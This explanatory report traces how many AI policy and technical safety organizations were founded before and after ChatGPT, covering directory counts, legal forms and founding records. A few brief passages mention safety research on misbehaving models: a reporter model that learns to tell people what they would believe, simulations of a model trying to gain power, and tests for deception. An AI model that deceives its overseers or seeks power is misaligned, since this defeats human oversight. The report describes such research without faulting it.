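# New AI policy organizations and new technical AI safety organizations since ChatGPT

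## The two kinds of organization and what changed in 2023

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or it acts in ways its developers did not intend. People have founded AI safety organizations since the 2000s. Some do research and engineering on AI systems, and others work on the laws and policies that govern the companies building them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, founders started many more organizations of both kinds, and AI became one of the most discussed subjects in Congress.

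### What each kind does

A technical safety organization is a nonprofit, company or research group that mainly does research or engineering to make AI systems safer or to test them. Much of this work is alignment research, which looks for ways to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers study how a neural network works internally to produce its outputs. Other groups run evaluations, in which they give a model a series of tasks to learn what it can do, especially whether it can do anything dangerous.

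The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit founded in April 2021, was doing both theory and testing by 2022. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland described its theoretical problem in an August 2022 survey of the technical field. In this problem, developers train one model, the predictor, to forecast events and act on its forecasts, and they want a second model, the reporter, to tell them what the predictor believes. If they train the reporter on answers that people have labeled, it may learn to give whatever answer a person would believe, since a person is simpler to model than the AI. Paul Christiano's team at ARC was looking for a training method that avoids this. Beth Barnes, also at ARC, was building simulated situations in which a language model tries to gain power, to measure how close a given model was to succeeding.

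A policy organization mainly studies, proposes or presses for rules on AI. Think tanks mainly produce research and advice for officials, while advocacy groups mainly try to persuade officials or the public to adopt particular measures, through lobbying, advertising or protest. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which the entrepreneur Daniel Colson launched in August 2023, shows how quickly such an organization can start work. It needed no computing cluster or access to anyone's models. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that within about two months AIPI had met two dozen lawmakers, had published polling and research that Axios and Vox picked up, and was planning to move into formal lobbying.

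### The field in late 2022

Larsen and Lifland listed 24 technical efforts, ranging from company teams to one person's summer project. They estimated that OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) 20 to 25 full-time equivalents, and Anthropic, then a year old, perhaps 35 technical staff in all. The independent groups were smaller. Conjecture, a startup, had about 20 people, Redwood Research 12 to 15 researchers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 11, the Center for AI Safety 7 to 10, and ARC three. The ten independent nonprofits and startups in the table had between 80 and 100 people in total, roughly as many as the three companies. These figures are rough, based on about 75 hours' work, and include only a few academics because Larsen and Lifland did not know most of the academic work well. Five of the ten independent groups started or went public between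 February and August 2022, so new technical groups were already forming before ChatGPT was released.

A handful of institutes did the policy work, most of them in universities: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, two centers at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there. Outside the universities, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, made grants and ran campaigns on several catastrophic risks, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised British officials. Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), received $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance, according to Matsakis. Hardly any of these organizations existed mainly to lobby Congress on AI. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency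 exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's biggest backers, collapsed, which was a shock to donors to both policy and technical safety work.

### The events that created demand for policy work

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), and the investment bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users about a month later. Bove (2023) noted in *The A.I. revolution is here* that TikTok took nine months to reach that size and Instagram about two and a half years. Legislators and their voters could now try the technology themselves.

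On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI output, an auditing system, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. People would have to draft each of those measures and defend it to officials. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Six months later, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting the worldwide conversation about AI risk and listed later developments, including congressional hearings, emergency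 White House meetings, and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. The institute was judging its own influence, and its list shows only that these developments came after the letter.

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI on May 16, 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). None of them represented a think tank or an advocacy group, though some established groups sent letters, including the engineers' association IEEE-USA and the consumer group Public Knowledge (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). A single hearing is weak evidence, but it suggests that there was room for new policy specialists.

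Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. A policy group that discussed extinction risk with a senator's office could now cite the companies' own chief executives.

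President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to produce guidelines for testing. The Secretary of Energy was told to develop further testing tools and to consult civil society and third-party evaluators as appropriate, which gave technical organizations as well as policy ones a chance to contribute. The order was rescinded on January 20, 2025, according to NIST's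 *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

On November 1, 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK government (2023) convened the summit and brought in both the United States and China. Ministers also told Parliament that they had launched an AI Safety Institute, which they called the first in the world, to test models and do safety research inside government.

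By October 20, when Matsakis was writing, several well-funded AI think tanks had already appeared in Washington. That was ten days before the executive order and twelve before the Bletchley declaration, so neither can have prompted their founding, though the founders may have seen official action coming. The order and the summit could still keep up demand for such groups by giving officials deadlines to meet and technical questions to settle.

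### Legal forms

The founders of a US organization have to choose its legal form, which determines how much it may lobby, whether it may take part in elections, and what it can offer its funders.

| Form | Lobbying | Elections | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | No campaigning for or against candidates | Tax-deductible gifts |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organization | Unlimited, if it serves the organization's purpose | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | Gifts, generally not deductible |
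| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited independent spending; no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | Unlimited contributions, including from companies and unions |
| Public benefit corporation | No charity-law limit | May give to super PACs, as other companies may | Investment and sales |

The limit on lobbying still leaves charities free to do much policy work, because tax law defines lobbying narrowly. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) describes it as trying to influence legislation, either by contacting legislators or by urging the public to contact them. The definition generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a committee has requested, and conversations with executive agencies about matters other than legislation. A think tank could therefore have spent months advising NIST on its testing guidelines without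 lobbying in this sense.

By default, a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS considers staff and volunteer time as well as money, and applies no fixed percentage. Most charities may choose a formula instead. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which, by Chung's rates, no more than $62,500 may be spent on appeals to the public. The charity pays a 25% tax on any excess and can lose its exemption if it goes too far over the limit for several years. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that less than 2% of eligible charities use the formula.

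Lobbying can be a 501(c)(4)'s only activity. Founders who also want tax-deductible donations can run a charity alongside it, but a charity that has lost its status for lobbying too much cannot simply become a 501(c)(4). A charity must give the IRS the names of its large donors, while a 501(c)(4) has to report only the amounts its large donors gave. Neither generally has to make the names public, so any account of who funded the new groups will have gaps.

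Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a committee must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year. It must also name its donors. This does not always reveal where the money came from, because a donor may be another organization that has passed on someone else's money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* acknowledges.

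The public benefit corporation suits founders who want investors. It is a for-profit company, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The public cannot enforce this duty. Only holders of at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) may sue over it. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require more. Choosing this form is some evidence of what the founders intended, but rather little evidence of what the company does from day to day.

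### Sorting the organizations

Technical and policy organizations differ in the work their staff do, though in some organizations the staff do both. Legal form doesn't distinguish them, since an interpretability laboratory and a think tank can both be 501(c)(3) charities.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) grew out of Barnes's project at ARC and became an independent organization. Apollo Research designs tests to detect deception by AI models. Both advise governments, but they count as technical organizations because they spend most of their effort on testing and base their advice on it.

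The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify. In 2022 Larsen and Lifland described its work as technical research, infrastructure and building interest in safety among machine-learning researchers. By May 2023 it described its mission as research, field-building and advocacy, and Matsakis found that by that October it had registered its first federal lobbyist. Research and support for researchers still look like the larger part of its work, so it counts as a technical organization that also lobbies, though someone who gave the lobbying more weight could reasonably disagree. Its classification does not affect any count of organizations founded after ChatGPT, because it dates from about March 2022.

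Epoch AI is a hybrid because it fits neither definition well. Its staff study the trends that drive AI progress and forecast the economic and social effects. People who make AI systems safer or press for rules can use Epoch's figures, but neither activity is its main work.

The rest of this report classifies organizations by their main activity, regardless of legal form, and identifies hybrids by name. It separately counts government institutes, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), and the safety and policy teams inside AI companies, because a minister or chief executive can create or close one without having to find a founder or persuade a donor.

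## Directory counts: how many organizations were founded each year

No government keeps a register of AI safety organizations, and their founders file the same papers as the founders of any other charity or company. Counts therefore depend on lists made by people in the field, most of which don't include founding dates. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives a founding year for every organization it lists, so it can show how many of each kind started before and after ChatGPT.

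### How McAleese made the lists

Stephen McAleese looked for organizations with ordinary web searches and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web at length and writes a report. He then visited the organizations' websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked at each. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, also shared data with him.

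His technical list covers alignment, interpretability, evaluations and the security of AI systems. His non-technical list covers policy, governance and advocacy, but it also includes the funder Open Philanthropy and some forecasters, so it is slightly broader than a list of policy organizations.

McAleese reported 70 technical organizations with 629 FTEs, of which 67, with 604 FTEs, were still active. He also reported 49 non-technical organizations with 500 FTEs. Three years earlier he had estimated about 300 people in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, so by his figures the field grew from about 400 to about 1,100. He also noted that the number of researchers using the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. The tag count is weaker evidence of growth, because researchers choose their own tags and a fashionable one attracts people who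 were already doing the work.

The totals in the text differ slightly from the tables. The technical table has 69 rows, one fewer than the text's total, because McAleese had entered Apart Research twice and did not change the total when he merged the two entries. The non-technical table has 45 rows and 489 FTEs, while the text has 49 and 500. Six organizations are in both tables: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI, DeepMind, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and Britain's AI Security Institute. The 114 rows therefore cover 108 organizations. Only the rows have dates, so a yearly count has to start from them.

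### Why the growth rates are a poor guide

McAleese found that an exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with organizations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%. He fitted a straight line to the non-technical data and reported growth of approximately 30% a year. That cannot be a constant rate, because a straight line rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises.

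The non-technical table has one organization by 2010 and 45 by 2025, an average gain of about three a year. If the gain were the same every year, annual growth would fall from 30% when there are ten organizations to less than 7% when there are 45.

The 30% may be an average over the whole period, since going from one organization to 45 in 15 years takes compound growth of 29% a year. But the one organization in 2010 is DeepMind, which McAleese dated from the company's founding rather than the hiring of its first policy staff. If the calculation starts with the six organizations in the table by 2014, the average falls to 20%.

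The exponential curve for technical organizations is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how growth changed from year to year. By the dates in the table, the number of technical organizations grew fastest, in percentage terms, just before ChatGPT's release, and the number of non-technical organizations grew fastest just after it. The technical number rose by 56% in 2021, 56% in 2022 and 26% in 2023. The non-technical number rose by 11%, 19% and 28% in the same years, and by 34% in 2024.

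The FTE curves add little to this because they mostly repeat the founding dates, with larger organizations weighted more heavily. They count each organization's 2025 staff from the year it was founded, so they show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the company was new.

### A recount by founding year

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so almost all organizations dated 2022 or earlier were founded before it. In the table below, the first and third columns of figures count every row in McAleese's tables. The second and fourth leave out rows that are not new, independent organizations.

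| Year | Technical, all rows | Technical, independent | Non-technical, all rows | Policy, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 2024 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020–2022 | 26 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| 2023–September 2025 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 14 |

For the years after 2022, the count excludes three technical rows: the AI Security Institute, the British government's research funding agency ARIA, and a safety team at Meta. It also excludes five non-technical rows that are government bodies or close to it: the AI Security Institute again, its American counterpart, the European AI Office, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the China AI Safety and Development Association. Excluding the two Chinese bodies is debatable, and counting them as independent would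 raise the number of policy foundings from 14 to 16.

The count also excludes MIRI, which was founded in 2000. McAleese lists it as closing in the technical table and opening in the non-technical table in 2024, which is a fair way to record a change of work but doesn't represent the founding of a new organization.

The same rules apply to the years before ChatGPT. The count excludes Anthropic because its row represents the safety staff of an AI company. The Center for AI Safety counts once, as a technical organization, and Epoch AI counts in neither column because it is a hybrid.

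Policy foundings sped up after 2022, from two a year in 2020 through 2022 to five in 2023 and eight in 2024. The numbers are small, but if foundings had come at a steady rate from January 2020 to September 2025, a split at least as heavily weighted to the later period as the actual one (six through 2022 and 14 since) would happen only about 4% of the time. Technical foundings had already risen from three in 2020 to 13 in 2022, and their total since then is only slightly higher than their total for 2020 through 2022. More technical than policy organizations were founded in every year.

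The technical total is flat in large part because it includes university groups. Of the 24 technical foundings in 2020–2022, nine are professors' research groups, one is a student team at Harvard and one is a single researcher, Stephen Byrnes. Only two of the 27 later foundings are university groups. A professor's group lacks a clear founding date like a nonprofit's, because the professor may have run a laboratory for years before turning it to AI safety. Without all these entries, technical foundings rise from 13 in the earlier period to 25 in the later one, and the yearly figures from 2020 to 2024 are 1, 5, 7, 8 and 13. On that count, new technical nonprofits and companies also became much more common after ChatGPT, though the rise had begun before it. The claim that technical foundings leveled off after 2022 is therefore weak, but the claim that policy foundings sped up holds with or without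 university groups.

The low figures for 2025 probably do not mean that the boom had ended. When a reader told McAleese that his curves seemed to be flattening, he replied that it was only September. The partial year explains only part of the drop, since five technical foundings in nine months would make about seven in a full year, still under half the 2024 figure. New organizations also take time to build a website and attract attention, so a list made from web searches tends to miss the youngest ones.

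### Testing the list against the AISafety.com map

People in the field also use the map of organizations at AISafety.com. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a redesign of this map, which first appeared in 2023. The map sorts organizations, programs and projects into 16 categories, including governance, advocacy, empirical research and conceptual research, as well as blogs, podcasts and funders. It does not give founding dates, so it can't replace McAleese's list, but it includes organizations he missed.

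The March 2026 version of the map has 47 entries whose first category is governance or advocacy, and McAleese's tables lack 27 of them (57%). Of the 57 entries whose first category is empirical or conceptual research, the tables lack 19 (a third). Some of the missing entries are tiny, a few are websites or individuals, and the map is six months newer than the tables. Even so, McAleese's search seems to have missed policy organizations much more often than technical ones, so the true gap between the two kinds is probably narrower than in his list.

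Some of the missing policy groups are sizable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, had 34 employees in spring 2026, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). That would have made it the third-largest entry in the non-technical table, after the European AI Office and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The tables do include the much smaller AI Policy Institute, with one full-time-equivalent employee.

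An organization's year in a directory can depend on whether the compiler goes by its founding or its launch. According to *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023. They did not announce its launch until March 6, 2024 (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*).

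The tables also omit the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank launched by Rethink Priorities, according to its *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In June 2023, *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (2023) still presented the work as that of a team within Rethink Priorities. By January 2024 the institute was receiving grants under its own name, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024). It therefore launched between those dates, most likely in 2023. Its work began before it took its current name, as did that of METR, the former ARC project, which McAleese dated to 2023.

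McAleese also missed three smaller policy groups that started after ChatGPT's release. The Secure AI Project promotes safety legislation in the states and Congress. The AI Policy Network seeks bipartisan support for federal policies to prepare for much more capable AI. The Midas Project monitors AI companies. Their exact founding years don't affect the total for the whole period. Adding these three groups plus ARI and IAPS raises the number of independent policy organizations founded between 2023 and September 2025 from 14 to 19.

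The missing technical organizations include Coordinal Research, which builds tools to speed up alignment research, and Workshop Labs, a company that makes personalized models meant to keep people from losing influence as AI takes over their work. Both appear to have been founded in 2025. Safe Superintelligence, a much better-known company started by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is also missing. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, another directory, dates it to 2024. Its place on a list of safety organizations is debatable because it intends to build superintelligence itself, and the AISafety.com map places it first among the companies developing more capable AI. Counting all three would raise the technical total from 27 to 30.

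| Version of the count | Technical, 2020–2022 | Technical, 2023–September 2025 | Policy, 2020–2022 | Policy, 2023–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 26 | 30 | 8 | 20 |
| Independent organizations | 24 | 27 | 6 | 14 |
| Independent, without university groups and individuals | 13 | 25 | 6 | 14 |
| Independent, with the eight missing organizations | 24 | 30 | 6 | 19 |

The last line is only a partial correction, and it favors the later period because all eight added organizations started after ChatGPT. The map also lists older organizations that McAleese missed, such as the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group founded in 2021, and more new ones than these eight. One of the new ones is the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group with nine staff, which launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*.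 A full correction would raise the figures for both periods, so the 19 policy organizations are best read as a minimum.

Some of McAleese's dates are also doubtful. He dated Truthful AI, Owain Evans's nonprofit that studies deception and hidden reasoning in large language models, to 2016. Nobody had built such models by then, so the date probably marks an earlier stage of Evans's career. The organization is several years younger, and if it began in 2023 or later, the technical total for the later period rises by one more. McAleese also dated OpenAI to 2016, although its founders announced it in December 2015. Such errors can change a yearly count by one or two, which matters when the count is five or eight. The totals for the two periods are more reliable.

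### Academia, China and broad institutes

A researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organizations rather than the people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organization. Some employees of safety organizations do other work, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected it to be too low overall. McAleese agreed, saying that he was using the first number as a proxy for the second and might add a category for people outside the listed organizations.

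In a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, written about a year and a half after his 2022 estimate, he had already said that the number of people in academia had probably grown faster than the number in new organizations linked to effective altruism. His 2025 tables list only two university groups that started after 2022. If he was right, the tables missed a good deal of technical work at universities during the years when policy organizations were multiplying. But they may not have missed many new technical organizations, because a professor can take up AI safety without founding one.

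The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their subject AI safety, and suggested that McAleese look through Chinese research institutes. McAleese asked for their names. His technical table has one clearly Chinese group, led by Yaodong Yang at Peking University. But EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported that Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that follows the field, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, which helps explain why a search for organizations would miss them. Any conclusion from McAleese's list about where people founded safety organizations applies mainly to North America and Europe.

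McAleese's count is instead too high for broad institutes. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, noted that McAleese had given it 25 FTEs, although it also works on ethics and the humanities and perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The researcher expected similar overcounts elsewhere, such as at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society. McAleese answered that he had guessed what fraction of each organization worked on AI safety, might have guessed too high, and could lower the figure.

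In notes to his earlier estimate, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he gave the Leverhulme Centre a conservative figure of five, because many of the 21 fellows on its page worked at other organizations. The rise to 25 does not necessarily mean that the centre hired anyone. Part of the apparent growth in non-technical staff from 100 to 500 therefore comes from a change of judgment. Another part comes from government, since five official or semi-official bodies account for 100 of the table's 489 FTEs. The table gives one of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association, ten FTEs, but *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes it as a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own.

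These problems affect the staff estimates more than the founding counts. The Leverhulme Centre, for example, was founded in 2016, so it does not count as a new organization however many people work there.

### The MATS census and double counting

A larger count may settle some of these questions. In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to find every organization that works on AI safety, whether through research, policy or training, and to record or estimate each one's headcount and annual spending. The contractor worked for several weeks, almost entirely from public information. The personal notes from the job, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, say that MATS would probably publish a formal report later in the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

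The notes do not give the census totals, but they show why such totals are hard to produce. The contractor kept finding the same people at different organizations. One man held senior positions at four of them, and Kidd explained that he had long funded safety organizations and had often taken a leading or advisory role in those he funded. Adding up team pages would count him four times. Contractors, on the other hand, can be undercounted. The person who compiled the census was left out of the count because they were not on any organization's staff list.

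Other organizations devote only part of their effort to AI. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages expenses for 26 research groups, some of which work on dangers other than AI. Its budget also overlaps with the budgets of those groups and of the funder whose grants it helps administer. Non-Trivial, a program for young researchers, covers biosecurity, climate and global health as well as AI, which takes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort. A compiler can easily count a fifth of its budget toward AI, but it makes little sense to count a fifth of an organization as founded in a given year. The contractor expected such cases to become far more common as organizations with wider aims routinely take up AI safety.

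The contractor also found many websites that someone seemed to have built in a burst of enthusiasm and then abandoned. These state the problem, appeal for help and give a contact address, but show no sign of later work. One of the examples in the notes may still be active, though quiet. It is harder to tell whether a policy group is active than a technical one, because technical organizations usually publish papers or code, while an advocacy group can consist of only a web page or do most of its work in private meetings. A count of policy organizations will therefore be too high if it includes every group without visible work, and too low if it leaves them all out.

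Failure First's directory does not resolve such cases. Its 117 entries include METR twice and the American government's AI safety institute in both its old and new forms. They also include websites, international standards and a joint research project whose own description reads "not a standalone org." The directory's total is therefore not evidence of a larger field, although it is nearly three times the number of rows in McAleese's non-technical table.

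### Organizations that closed before anyone counted them

All 117 entries in Failure First's directory are marked active. In a field with so many young organizations, some would have closed, so the compilers either left out closed organizations or did not check. Omitting closed organizations creates survivorship bias, which makes foundings in earlier years look fewer than they were. Suppose founders started six policy groups in 2021 and six in 2024, and four of the 2021 groups closed before 2025. A list of groups with active websites in 2025 would include two from 2021 and six from 2024, so foundings would appear to have tripled.

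McAleese guarded against this error in one of his tables. The technical table has a column for the year of closure, with entries for MIRI's technical program, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a group at New York University. The non-technical table has no such column, so his evidence for a rise in policy foundings comes from the table more exposed to the error. The error is unlikely to account for the whole rise. About nine policy organizations would have to have started in 2020–2022 and closed without being listed, in addition to the six that survived, for the founding rate to match that of 2023–2025. That seems like a lot for a field with few policy organizations before ChatGPT, but two or three is quite possible.

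The AISafety.com map handles closures better. *Map of AI Safety v2* included a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, on the view that seeing them is useful. If the graveyard listed founding and closing dates, readers could count how many policy groups were active each year, not only how many surviving groups were founded that year.

### Size, money and work inside companies

A founding count treats every organization equally regardless of size, and most of the new ones are very small. By McAleese's estimates, the 27 technical organizations that started after 2022 had a median of three FTEs, and the 14 new policy organizations had a median of five. METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Apollo Research together had 79 of the 187 FTEs at the new technical organizations.

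Funding varies even more between organizations. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion in two years and had an estimated 50 employees, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, but its entire public output seemed to be a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. A directory counts it as one founding, the same as Orthogonal, a theoretical research group with one full-time-equivalent employee. A donor could not use a directory to determine whether either organization had made AI safer, or which had done more.

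A good deal of technical safety work takes place inside AI companies, and the number of organizations founded each year does not change when a company starts, expands or closes a safety team. McAleese estimated 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is half of Larsen and Lifland's 2022 estimate. McAleese based such figures partly on published research, which may not reveal how many people did it. For policy work, he gave OpenAI and DeepMind ten FTEs each and did not list Anthropic. The researcher from the Leverhulme Centre questioned why the list treated the companies differently, and McAleese said he would include more of them.

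## Founding records of policy think tanks, advocacy groups and campaigns

Launch announcements, tax filings and organizations' own histories often show who started an organization, what the founders did before, and whether a larger body paid the first salaries. Directory entries rarely include this information. Founders usually write these records to win over donors and officials, so the records are better evidence of names, dates and legal form than of influence. Some founders later revise their announcements without noting the change.

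### 2023: protesters, lobbyists and researchers

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risk from AI, and the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute's open letter, then two months old, inspired the name. The group wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control.

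In its first year, PauseAI protested outside the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and it organized protests in 13 countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024. It is legally a Dutch foundation, according to Longterm Wiki. PauseAI US is a separate organization, so a directory with a single entry for PauseAI covers two organizations. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild-animal welfare at a think tank.

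Control AI also began as a campaign. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group to October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written that month, lists the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, under both Control AI and Conjecture, a technical alignment startup. This does not show whether Conjecture funded the new group. The paper argues that voluntary commitments from AI companies would not be enough. It proposes a multinational consortium to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight and a global cap on the computing power used to train a model.

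ControlAI's first campaign opposed responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability. The group objected that such policies let a company keep scaling without a limit. It credits itself with keeping an endorsement of them out of the Bletchley summit's communiqué, and with the British prime minister's refusal to use the term. The dates fit these claims badly, because the group says the campaign ran in November and December 2023, but governments agreed on the Bletchley declaration on November 1. Lobbying in October may have helped, though the endorsement could have been left out for other reasons. From December until June 2024 the group campaigned against deepfakes, a subject more familiar to most voters. ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain, which is a nonprofit form, and a 501(c)(4) in the United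 States.

The Center for AI Safety took a more conventional route into politics by forming a sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4) in July 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, became the fund's unpaid president. According to the fund's *Action Fund Team*, its director, Varun Krovi, had been a congressional chief of staff and had worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

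The fund started small. For 2023, the year covered by its first tax filing, Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists two employees, $718,870 in revenue and $139,139 in spending. Krovi was paid $80,208, more than half of the spending. The filing gives the fund's purpose as reducing societal-scale risks from AI through federal and state policy. The CAIS Action Fund's current website puts American leadership in AI and protection from national-security threats first, and its priorities start with chip manufacturing, so it is not a reliable source for the fund's original aim.

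Daniel Colson launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023 with an opinion poll. He had co-founded a personal-assistant company and Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and had researched sociology and military theory. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for AIPI between July 18 and 21. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. It also reported that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, wording close to that of the Center for AI Safety's statement from May.

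According to the release, Colson expected polling to lead to laws because politicians want to side with the majority. Few voters were yet choosing candidates because of their positions on AI, so the institute would keep showing lawmakers how large the majority was. It also aimed to "gauge and shape public opinion," which is some reason to be cautious about its poll questions. The release is inconsistent about the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, giving 83% in its summary and 86% in its list of findings. AIPI calls itself a think tank, but its stated mission was to pressure lawmakers, which makes it an advocacy group that does research.

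The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is closer to a conventional think tank and seems to have grown out of an 11-person team at Rethink Priorities. Michael Aird gave an unusually frank account of that team in *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* in June 2023. It had four workstreams, on computing power, China, AI companies' safety practices and American regulation, and most had begun only that spring. Aird wrote that officials wanted more work than the staff could supply. He thought that, compared with 2022, the team should work more on domestic legislation and somewhat less on companies, produce shorter papers, and do more to promote particular proposals, though still less promotion than research. The three people working on American regulation would spend the next three months mainly advising better-connected people at other organizations.

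This is better evidence of how the events of 2023 affected policy work than a launch announcement would be, because Aird was explaining a change of plan as it happened. He was also inviting funders to get in touch, which gave him a reason to stress demand. But a second Rethink Priorities team, which helped launch new projects, changed course in the same month. According to *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy* (2023), the team's leaders revised a month-old plan partly because some AI work had come to look more tractable.

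Rethink Priorities launched IAPS in September. The institute's podcast released a three-minute introduction on September 26, and over the next six weeks it covered reports on correcting faulty models after release, AI chip smuggling into China, cybersecurity frameworks and international safety dialogues. IAPS could publish quickly because much of the work was under way before the team had that name. In June, Erich Grunewald was already studying chip smuggling for the team, and Oliver Guest was studying unofficial diplomacy between the United States and China.

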